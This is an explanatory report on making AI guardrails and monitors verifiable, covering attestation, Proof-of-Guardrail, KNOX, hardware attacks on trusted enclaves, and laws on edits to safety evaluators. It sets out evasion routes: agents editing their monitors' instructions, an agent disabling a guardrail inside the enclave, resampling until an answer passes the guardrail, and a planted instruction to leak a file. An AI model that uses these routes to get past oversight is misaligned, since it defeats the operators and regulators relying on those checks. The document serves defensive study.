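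Anthropic also uses a Claude model to monitor its agents. In February 2026, this supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other Claude models filtered and summarised the alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test with 187 simulated attacks, the supervisor detected 91%. The test did not include the filter, which might discard some correct alerts. The supervisor, the filter and the automated code reviewer are all evaluators that an agent could weaken by editing their instructions, so a person has to approve changes to those instructions as well.

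## Proving to outsiders that a guardrail ran

Approvals, logs and test probes help a company keep track of its own guardrail, but its customers and regulators can't see them. Suppose the farm-supply shop advertises that Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks every answer from its chatbot. The shop has edit access, so an engineer could loosen the guardrail, or the shop could switch it off to save money. A customer who asks about pesticides would see the same kind of answer either way, and has to take the shop's word that the guardrail ran.

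An outsider needs evidence from something the shop doesn't control. The shop could publish its code and still run different code on its server. A published hash or a signed release wouldn't prove which code ran, because the shop itself would produce both.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gets this evidence from the hardware. The operator runs the guardrail inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area of a machine described earlier. The TEE holds a signing key that the operator is not supposed to be able to reach. One exchange with the chatbot then goes as follows:

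1. The shop loads a public program, which contains the guardrail, into the TEE.
2. The TEE computes a hash of the program, called the measurement, m.
3. The customer sends a question x, and the program produces an answer r.
4. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), which ties the question to the answer.
5. The TEE signs a document that contains both m and d.
6. The customer receives the answer and the signed document.

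The customer, or an app acting for them, makes three checks. The signature must lead back to a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider. The measurement m must match the hash that the customer computes from the public program. The value d must match the hash of the question the customer sent and the answer that came back.

If the shop raises the threshold in the program from 0.50 to 0.60, m changes and the second check fails. If the shop rewrites the answer after the guardrail approves it, the third check fails. But the measurement covers only what the TEE hashed at the start, so the measured program has to include the threshold, the rules and every other setting.

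### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for proving to outsiders that an AI agent's guardrail ran. Their main difficulty was that customers need to know which guardrail ran, while developers want to keep their agents secret. For example, a shop's instructions to its chatbot may be the only part of the product that competitors couldn't quickly copy.

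One solution splits the software in two. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) measures this wrapper. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent as a secret input, which isn't part of the measurement. Inside the TEE, the agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper's relay, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it, including inputs, tool calls and answers.

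The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses tools and answers messages on services such as Telegram. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model and ran in a Nitro Enclave, a TEE on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To test the system, the researchers acted as a dishonest developer and changed one thing at a time.

| Alteration | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement m | 10 of 10 |
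| One random byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Hash d | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures are meant to detect these changes, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed. None of the 210 trials involved a developer who left the guardrail intact and tried to get around it.

The protection slows the agent. Jin and colleagues timed two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and the fact-checking program Loki, as well as the agent's answers.

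| Task | Outside the TEE | Inside the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing an answer in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing an answer in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Times varied a lot between messages, so the individual percentages are rough. Producing the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Few customers would notice the delay in a chatbot that already takes two seconds to answer.

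The price difference is larger. The TEE needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that can run the agent. Over a 30-day month, that is $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference comes from memory, because a Nitro Enclave has to hold all of the guardrail's software in memory, including its own small operating system. A company that already rents large machines would probably see a much smaller increase.

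### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails worked. On ToxicChat, a collection of labelled chatbot exchanges, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If it performed the same way on the shop's 100 harmful and 5,000 harmless questions a day, it would block 54 harmful questions and about 550 harmless ones. The other 46 harmful questions would get answers, and each answer could come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The real figures might be better or worse because the shop's questions differ from ToxicChat's, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on the guardrail's accuracy.

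Customers can check the measurement only if the guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can download a copy and test attacks on it until a harmful answer gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that passes its guardrail and still misleads investors. The developer has edit access but uses an input attack instead, because the attestation would expose an edit.

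The developer may not even need to be skilful. Suppose the agent writes five versions of a harmful answer, and the guardrail catches each with a probability of 0.54, independently of the others. At least one version then gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.54⁵ ≈ 0.95

and the developer can send the customer that version with its proof. Versions of the same answer resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the customer never learns how many versions the guardrail rejected.

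The wrapper is another weak point because it starts the private agent after the TEE has taken the measurement. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might therefore switch off the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code. This would stop the simplest version of the attack, but developers could no longer add their own programs, and any flaw in the wrapper would remain.

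In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent each message to OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, and received a verdict. The measurement covers the wrapper's code but not the model, so all three checks would still succeed if OpenRouter replaced Llama Guard 3 with a weaker model. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter server, but the customer still has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model.

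Another gap in the Telegram demonstration is that its signed document covers the answer but not the question. Suppose a customer asks whether two pesticides can go in the same shed, and the agent replies "Yes, that is safe." The developer could have obtained a signed document for that reply when the agent gave it to a harmless question about storing seeds. The full design prevents this by including the question, x, in the hash. The demonstration agent also writes "tee_verified: true" in the chat, but any chatbot could write that. Only the signed document counts as evidence, and most customers will need software to check it.

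Few customers will read the guardrail's code either. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and users to agree over time on which public guardrails are good enough, so a customer would only have to compare m with a recognised value. A company that wants to keep its classifier secret could let a regulator inspect it privately and publish the approved hash. Customers would have to trust the regulator's judgement of the classifier, but they could still check that the approved version ran.

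### KNOX and its record for regulators

A regulator needs to know more than whether a guardrail handled one answer, because an agent may carry out dozens of actions for a single task and the regulator may want to check every one. KNOX, the test environment that Duddu and colleagues designed for this purpose, runs the whole agent inside TEEs and keeps a signed record of its actions. The graphics processor that runs the models has its own TEE, and the record includes a hash of each model's weights. This closes the gap that OpenRouter left in Proof-of-Guardrail.

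KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner sees only the user's original request and writes a policy manifest before anything happens. The manifest lists the tool calls that the task should need, in order, along with four kinds of check:

- The trajectory guard allows a tool call only if it matches the next one on the list.
- The system-call guard limits what the agent's programs may ask of the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection.
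- The stop guard ends the task on a timeout, a resource limit or an outside signal.
- The regulation guard asks a language model, called the judge, whether sending someone's data complies with GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health records.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a sales report and e-mail the summary to an auditor. The manifest lists two calls, one to summarise the file and one to send the message to the auditor's address. The executor then opens the report, which contains a hidden instruction to send the file to a competitor. If the executor obeys, the monitor finds that the hash of the proposed call doesn't match the hash of the expected one, blocks the call and records the attempt.

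For its regulation guard, KNOX describes each disclosure by the sender, the recipient, the person the data concern, the type of data and the condition under which they are sent. The guard can't work by comparing hashes, because the same data may be legal to send to one recipient and illegal to send to another. A hospital's agent may be allowed to send lab results to an insurer for payment, but may break the law by sending them to a marketing firm.

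Each action and verdict becomes an entry in a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of entry i, ‖ joins values together, and cᵢ is the new end of the chain. A developer could compute a consistent chain for an invented run, so KNOX has the TEE sign the final value, along with a hash of how the entries branch when several agents share the work. Several regulators can then check the same record independently, without seeing the models' weights.

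### How accurate KNOX was

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executor models and 40 sets of simulated tools, such as e-mail, shopping and a command line, which returned placeholder replies. The trajectory, system-call and stop guards blocked every violation and allowed every permitted action, but the regulation guard was less reliable.

| Executor | Illegal disclosures blocked | Legal disclosures allowed |
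|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one illegal disclosure in five got through. The judge model was the same in all three cases, so a regulator can't assume that a judge tested with one agent will do as well with another. The percentages also rest on few disclosures, because the test set contained 75 illegal ones and Duddu and colleagues counted only those in which the executor sent the data.

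The other guards scored perfectly largely because of their design. A guard that checks each call for an exact match on a list can't allow a call that isn't there. It also blocks harmless calls that the planner didn't foresee, and it enforces a bad list as strictly as a good one. Duddu and colleagues accept the lost usefulness because KNOX is for testing, where a high share of blocked actions is useful information for a regulator.

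The system-call result also depended on restrictions in the operating system, because a forbidden request made from inside a tool's own code never passes through the monitor. In a separate set of 100 attempts, the monitor alone prevented every attempt that passed through it but only 48% of those that didn't, for a total of 74%. Adding the operating-system restrictions raised the total to 100%.

Building, hashing and signing KNOX's record added less than 1% to the running time in every test. These steps took between 18 and 53 milliseconds, for tasks that lasted from a few seconds to several minutes. The figures exclude the time the judge needs to reach its verdicts, which is likely to be far longer than the signing. They also exclude the slowdown from running the models in TEEs, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

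### What KNOX assumes

Duddu and colleagues treat the server's operating system as hostile, but they assume an attacker can mislead the agent only through outside material such as web pages and e-mails. They also assume the planner and executor are open models from trusted public sources. A company with a secret model doesn't fit that assumption, although protecting secret weights is one of KNOX's aims. A regulator could confirm that the company used the same weights throughout, but couldn't rule out a backdoor in them.

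The signed measurement also has a gap like the one in Proof-of-Guardrail. The measurement covers the protected machine's state at launch, but KNOX sets the operating-system restrictions later, separately for each request, so the signature alone can't show that they were in place. Duddu and colleagues describe how to add the restrictions to the measurement but leave this for future work.

KNOX doesn't cover attacks that need physical access to the machine. It also doesn't prevent side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. Whoever runs the server might use such an attack to learn parts of the model or the policy manifest.

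Even a flawless test record covers only what happened in the test environment. If a company removes the monitor when it releases the agent, the record remains valid but no longer describes the agent people use. Regulators would need new records from the live service, or proofs that customers can check themselves.

### Audits and zero-knowledge proofs

In an ordinary audit, people from outside the company examine its systems, settings and records. They can ask about things a signature doesn't show, such as whether the threshold makes sense, who may change it, and whether some traffic bypasses the guardrail. But an audit only describes the company as it was when the auditors visited. If the shop raises its threshold the following Monday, its audit certificate won't show the change. Jin and colleagues add that agents on open platforms may have no auditor that everyone trusts.

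A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show mathematically that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing secret data such as a model's weights. The customer needs only the proof and some public values to check it, and doesn't have to trust an auditor or a chip. But a language model performs billions of calculations for each token, and the proof has to account for all of them. Jin and colleagues say such proofs require prohibitive amounts of computation for machine learning, and they present TEEs as the efficient alternative.

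Proving that Anthropic computed its linear probe correctly should take fairly little computation, because the probe is small. But that proof wouldn't show that the probe's inputs came from the model that wrote the answer. To show that, the proof would also have to cover that model's calculations.

| Method | Whom the outsider must trust | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | The auditors | Whatever they examine, while they are there | Edits made afterwards |
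| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | One computation | Cost for large models |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the cloud provider and anyone who can reach the machine | The measured program and the results it commits to | Flaws in the hardware |

Proof-of-Guardrail can be combined with "attestable audits", which Jin and colleagues describe as earlier work. In these audits, a trusted execution environment runs the safety tests and signs the result, so that a user can confirm that a model passed. Any change to the model requires a new audit, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail lets a developer change the agent every day without repeating anything, as long as the guardrail stays the same.

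A regulator can learn nothing from attestation or zero-knowledge proofs about answers that came without a proof. During Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap, software on the contractors' side could have rejected every answer that lacked one, which would have made the fault obvious on the first day. That would have required someone to think of requiring proofs on those platforms.

### Attacks on the hardware

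Attestation is reliable only if the signing key stays secret and the measurement is accurate. Researchers have shown that hardware enclaves on the most widely used server chips are not tamper-proof against physical access. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, published earlier as part of a guide by the US research organisation RAND, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof in this way.

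Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used a device to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. They compared the patterns and recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

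A stolen key defeats all three of the customer's checks. A dishonest shop with the key could run its chatbot without a guardrail on any computer, copy the approved m from the public website, compute d from the real question and answer, and sign both. The signature would be valid, and both m and d would match. A company could use the same key to sign an invented KNOX record. Chuang and colleagues also passed the attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors while running programs with no TEE protection. Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on Intel and Nvidia TEEs.

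The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, doesn't require stealing a key (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). It uses a device that costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install and blocks some of the processor's writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if they were new. On Intel's TDX, this let the researchers replace the measurement of an altered program with that of an approved one, and the genuine hardware signed it. The operator of a weakened guardrail could use this to get an authentic signature on a false statement.

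A software update can't easily repair either fault. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in current chips. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD consider DDRop outside their threat models because it needs physical access. That position is reasonable if the danger comes from other customers of the same cloud, but less helpful when the proof is meant to check on the operator, who may own the building that houses the server.

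Some recent attacks don't need physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets the host of a machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP change the machine's memory or forge a valid attestation report. In The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), researchers from Germany's CISPA centre explain how a host could run its own code inside such a machine. That host could alter the guardrail after the hardware had measured it. AMD released updates for most of the affected processors in July and October 2025. Attestation reports include the machine's security version, so a customer's software can refuse a machine that lacks an update, though it can't refuse every machine to which somebody might attach a device.

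An attacker can also redirect the customer's connection without tampering with the genuine machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Proof-of-Guardrail should limit the damage, because its full design signs each answer together with the question, and the compromised machine couldn't produce that signature. The attacker could still read the customer's question.

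### Proving who keeps the machine

Until chip makers change the hardware, the best protection against physical attacks is to keep strangers away from the server. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes a second certificate to show outsiders who is guarding it. Every processor that supports a TEE has a unique identification number. A cloud provider or bank would sign a list of the numbers of the processors in its own data centres, and the customer's software would check that the number in the attestation is on the list. The check takes about five milliseconds. It works even if an attacker extracts a key from their own chip, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip, which isn't on the list.

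Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might, including technicians, contractors with access to the racks, anyone who handles a server in transit, and police with a warrant. The certificate also helps only if whoever guards the machine is independent of the operator the customer wants to check. A shop that rents a server from a large cloud provider would have to bribe or deceive someone in the provider's data centre to tamper with it, whereas a shop that keeps the server on its own premises would be signing its own certificate.

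## Law, standards and responsibility for edits

In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing the development of unethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs legislation. They argue that a robot cannot be responsible for its actions because it is a tool, and that people must answer for its behavior. At the time, several groups had drafted principles for robotics, but none of these drafts had led to a binding code.

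Several laws affect edits to safety evaluators, though few mention evaluators by name. The laws differ in whose edits they cover, what records they require and who checks them, and several of the most relevant do not apply yet.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most robots sold for work in Europe. It applies from 20 January 2027, so no authority has enforced it yet. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software company Solid Sands, says some manufacturers still underestimate how much they have to change by then. The regulation excludes most motor vehicles, all weapons and any machinery built for military or police use, so it doesn't cover the driverless cars that worry Winfield most or the autonomous weapons for which Arkin designed his governor.

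One of its safety requirements is called "protection against corruption", where corruption means damage or alteration. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional changes. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any change to its configuration, so it has to record a threshold change whether or not the change was approved.

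The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and to prevent operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. This resembles Winfield's proposal to hard-code a robot's rules, but it prohibits only dangerous changes, so a care home might still be allowed to make its robot slower.

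Two kinds of record have to exist.

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety system's decisions | Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |

An ethics layer with fixed rules, like the one in the shell game, probably doesn't count as self-evolving. After an accident, an investigator might therefore learn that someone changed the threshold on 3 June but not whether the evaluator approved the movement that hurt somebody. Under the European Union's regulation, both records exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine meets the safety requirements. The regulation gives an injured person no right to see them.

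Another requirement is that a lost network connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that switches off its ethics layer whenever it can't reach Winfield's server would have to be safe without that layer. An emergency stop must also stay in force until someone deliberately cancels it. A civilian machine built from Arkin's exclusive-OR table could break this rule, because a change in the evaluator's verdict could turn a stop into permission.

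Manufacturers can check their own machines and declare that they meet the requirements, unless the machine belongs to a listed category. Safety systems that learn and change their own behaviour are in a listed category that requires assessment by an outside body, but a small evaluator with handwritten rules may not need this assessment. After a machine is sold, authorities can demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance.

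### Standards and the Cyber Resilience Act

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that the phrase "adequately protected" leaves out, such as whether to use a password, a signature or a hardware key. If a manufacturer follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, which covers secure interfaces, logging and evidence collection. A draft gives no such presumption, so manufacturers may have to design their logs before they know what the final standard requires.

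The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard is written for factories, so a care home can't assume that its robot follows it. The British standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, is more relevant because it helps designers identify ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy. A designer could use it to recognise that a reversed evaluator is a hazard, but it is only guidance, so nobody has to follow it or prove that they did.

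The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software and many robots. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must protect programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. They must also provide a record of access and changes, though users may opt out. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. If somebody used a stolen key to rewrite a robot's rules, the manufacturer might have to report it even if the robot had not hurt anyone.

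The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Machinery Regulation treat an owner's changes differently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the user's permission makes a change legitimate, so an owner who loosens a rule has not breached the robot's security. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to prevent a dangerous change even if the owner wants it. A manufacturer can satisfy both laws by letting the owner control harmless settings and locking the dangerous ones, but it has to determine which settings are dangerous.

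### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, and on the most powerful general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of the Act's dates. The EU cites delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

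| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems for certain sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

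Three articles for high-risk systems matter most for edits. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short. If a company that kept logs for only six months found an eleven-month fault like Anthropic's in a high-risk system, the logs from the fault's first five months would already be gone.

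Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning its training data. An employee with permission to change the system isn't an unauthorised third party, so the article protects less against an engineer who raises a threshold to reduce complaints than against an intruder.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the duties of its provider, the company that originally put it on the market. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it changes the system's purpose. An employer that removes the checks from a hiring system could therefore become its legal provider. The farm-supply shop's chatbot is not high-risk, so none of these three articles applies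 to its guardrail.

If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the European Union's rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that weakens an old system's evaluator loses this exemption, but a company that replaces a bad evaluator with a better one could lose it too. Companies may therefore find it cheaper to leave a known but tolerable fault unfixed.

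#### Powerful models and missing filters

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A guardrail may be one way a developer reduces the risk. But the article doesn't require a report each time a guardrail's threshold changes, and an incident is usually serious only if it has caused harm. A classifier's failure to run for eleven months might not count as a serious incident if no one is known to have been harmed.

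The Omnibus deals with guardrails more directly in its new bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The European Union's explanation of the ban lists runtime prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Anyone who uses a system to make such images also breaks the ban, including when they bypass the system's safeguards to do so.

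According to the explanation, companies should also consider foreseeable ways to get round a safeguard "without significant technical modification". Deleting a separate filter from a downloaded package takes a few seconds, so a company might have to plan for it. Retraining the model's weights is more likely to count as a significant modification, though people already share retrained models that others can download. The passage is in the law's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the ban but creates no separate duty.

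#### Testing with a regulator

The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, each member state must now have at least one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. Companies choose whether to take part. Those that do can get written proof of their activities and an exit report, the kind of record Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX to support. But like an audit, the report covers only the version tested.

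### State laws in America

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

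The framework describes policy, so a developer can change individual thresholds without changing the framework. Whether a missing guardrail breaks the law depends partly on what the developer promised. If the developer's framework states that biological classifiers cover all traffic, leaving them off some of it could violate the law. A framework in which the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards" is harder to violate.

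Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An unauthorised change to model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers would therefore probably not have to report a guardrail failure that caused no known harm. The law requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but doesn't require an independent audit.

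New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A short deadline helps an authority react while a fault is still active, but only if the developer has noticed the fault. Anthropic took about eleven months to find its classifier gap, and the reporting period under such a law would normally start only after that discovery.

### Voluntary commitments

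A company can promise more than the law requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) governs the Risk Reports the company publishes every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep using it as described or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report, so outsiders may learn that a safeguard was weakened months after the change.

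The policy requires outside reviewers to examine a Risk Report if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader can't judge its conclusions from the public version. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped cause a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets either condition.

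The conditions for reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve it. The reviewer receives a nearly complete report and is asked to publish its comments within 30 days. Anthropic may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, except for confidential details. But the reviewer examines the report rather than the running system, so even a careful reader could not have discovered the classifier gap from the February 2026 report.

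Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed the policy's main procedures but not whether the results were safe. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. There were five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see if it lowers its standards, but they can't prevent it.

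In September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could examine changes to thresholds and exemption lists, but only if a company gave it that task and the necessary access.

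### A care robot with loosened rules

Suppose a care home in the EU buys a robot in March 2027 to deliver medicines. Like the hospital robot in the earlier example, it has a filter that blocks any action with a harm score of 5 or more. Squeezing past a person scores 6, so the robot stays behind slow residents and often delivers the medicines late. In June, the manager raises the limit to 7. In August, the robot squeezes past a resident with a walking frame, and she falls and breaks her hip.

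The Machinery Regulation already applies at that point. The robot should keep evidence of changes to its configuration, so an authority can establish that the limit was 5 when the robot arrived and 7 when the resident fell. The regulation doesn't explicitly require the record to name the person who made the change. If fourteen employees share one password, the record may show only when the limit was changed. Arkin would have required a named person to accept responsibility for the rule before the robot used it.

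Legal responsibility depends largely on how the manager made the edit. If the manufacturer supplied a menu that let operators raise the limit to 7, it has a serious legal problem, because the regulation required it to prevent operators from making dangerous changes and it can hardly argue that it didn't foresee the use of a setting in its own menu.

If the manager instead used a maintenance password found on the internet, the care home may have carried out a "substantial modification", and whoever does that legally becomes the manufacturer. The care home would then have had to assess the altered robot, write the technical documentation and declare on its own responsibility that the robot was safe, but it did none of this. The original manufacturer might still have to explain why a password available on the internet was enough to open the safety settings.

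However, the European Union defines substantial modification narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The added risk must also require one of two remedies:

- new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system
- extra measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong

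The higher limit clearly increases a risk. A lawyer for the resident could argue that a robot that squeezes past people needs a new contact sensor that stops its wheels, which would require a change to the safety control system. A lawyer for the care home could reply that the robot needs nothing new, because setting the limit back to 5 would remove the added risk. Oddly, under the second reading, the easier an edit is to undo, the less likely the editor is to become responsible as the manufacturer, even if the edit is just as dangerous while it lasts. No court has ruled on this, because the regulation does not apply yet.

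Other people could have made the same edit.

| Who raises the limit | Probable position under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Care home, through the manufacturer's menu | The manufacturer remains responsible and has probably broken the rule against dangerous settings |
| Care home, by getting past the lock | It becomes the manufacturer if the modification is substantial |
| Dealer, before delivery | The dealer becomes the manufacturer if the change might affect compliance |
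| Private owner, on a robot for their own use | The owner does not become the manufacturer |
| Intruder | The original manufacturer may have failed to protect the robot against foreseeable attacks |

The test for dealers is much broader than the one for care homes, because it covers any change that might affect compliance. Private owners are exempt, so someone who loosens the rules of their own robot doesn't have to produce the paperwork required of a manufacturer. The exemption doesn't determine whether the owner has to pay damages if the robot injures a visitor.

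Article 25 of the AI Act has a broader definition of substantial modification that might suit the care home better, but the Omnibus largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The European Union lists the articles those requirements should reflect, including the ones on logging and cybersecurity but not Article 25. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, the narrow definition will still determine who is responsible for a modified care robot in 2028.

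None of this directly pays for the resident's treatment. She could claim that the care home was negligent under national law. She might also sue under the EU's new product-liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts may also have to settle whether that evidence includes a log kept "exclusively" for the authorities.

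### Locking evaluators against their owners

The best argument for locking evaluators is that the owner usually isn't the person who gets hurt. The resident never agreed to a limit of 7 and may not have known the robot had a limit, while the manager benefits from the edit every day. Suppose squeezing past someone causes a fall once in 5,000 times, and the robot does it 20 times a day. On average, the first fall comes after 250 days, and until then the manager sees only that the medicines arrive on time. An honest and competent manager could mistakenly conclude that the edit is safe, so relying on the owner's good character isn't enough.

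Locks also make outside checks more useful. With locked rules, an authority can test one version thoroughly, then compare hashes to confirm that other robots have the same version. If every care home can rewrite the rules, the authority learns little about other robots by examining one.

The best argument for giving the owner edit access is that some locked rules will be wrong, and the owner may be the first to notice. For example, a care-home robot might treat anyone lying on the floor as a person to keep away from. When a resident fell, it would turn round and leave without raising an alarm. The staff would see the problem at once, but because the rule is locked, residents would remain in danger until the manufacturer fixed it, and the manufacturer may be slow, bankrupt or unwilling to admit the fault.

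Locks also give more power to the manufacturer, which already has the most edit access, and they can keep out independent researchers as well as owners. The outsiders who exposed the security problems of Unitree's G1 had to get past some of the manufacturer's protections. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a researcher who wants to test a robot that care homes use still has to deal with its locks.

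EU law requires manufacturers to prevent operators from making dangerous changes to machines. But if a machine has self-evolving behaviour, it must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to keep it safe. The regulation doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction, so a manufacturer could reserve that ability for its own engineers.

A fairer arrangement would let the care home make the limits stricter by itself, but loosening them would require approval from someone who neither sold the robot nor profits from faster deliveries, such as an independent safety engineer. The manufacturer would need the same approval to loosen the limits through an update. Researchers could have full access to robots that work away from the public. A trusted third party could hold the signing keys in case the manufacturer goes out of business, though it would have to protect them as carefully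 as the manufacturer did.

Edits that make limits stricter also need some control. If the manager lowers the harm limit from 5 to 1 and the service corridor is closed, the filter blocks every action in the example, including following a resident at walking pace. The robot then stands still with the medicines on board. Staff should therefore receive an alarm whenever the filter blocks every action, so that someone can deliver the medicines by hand.

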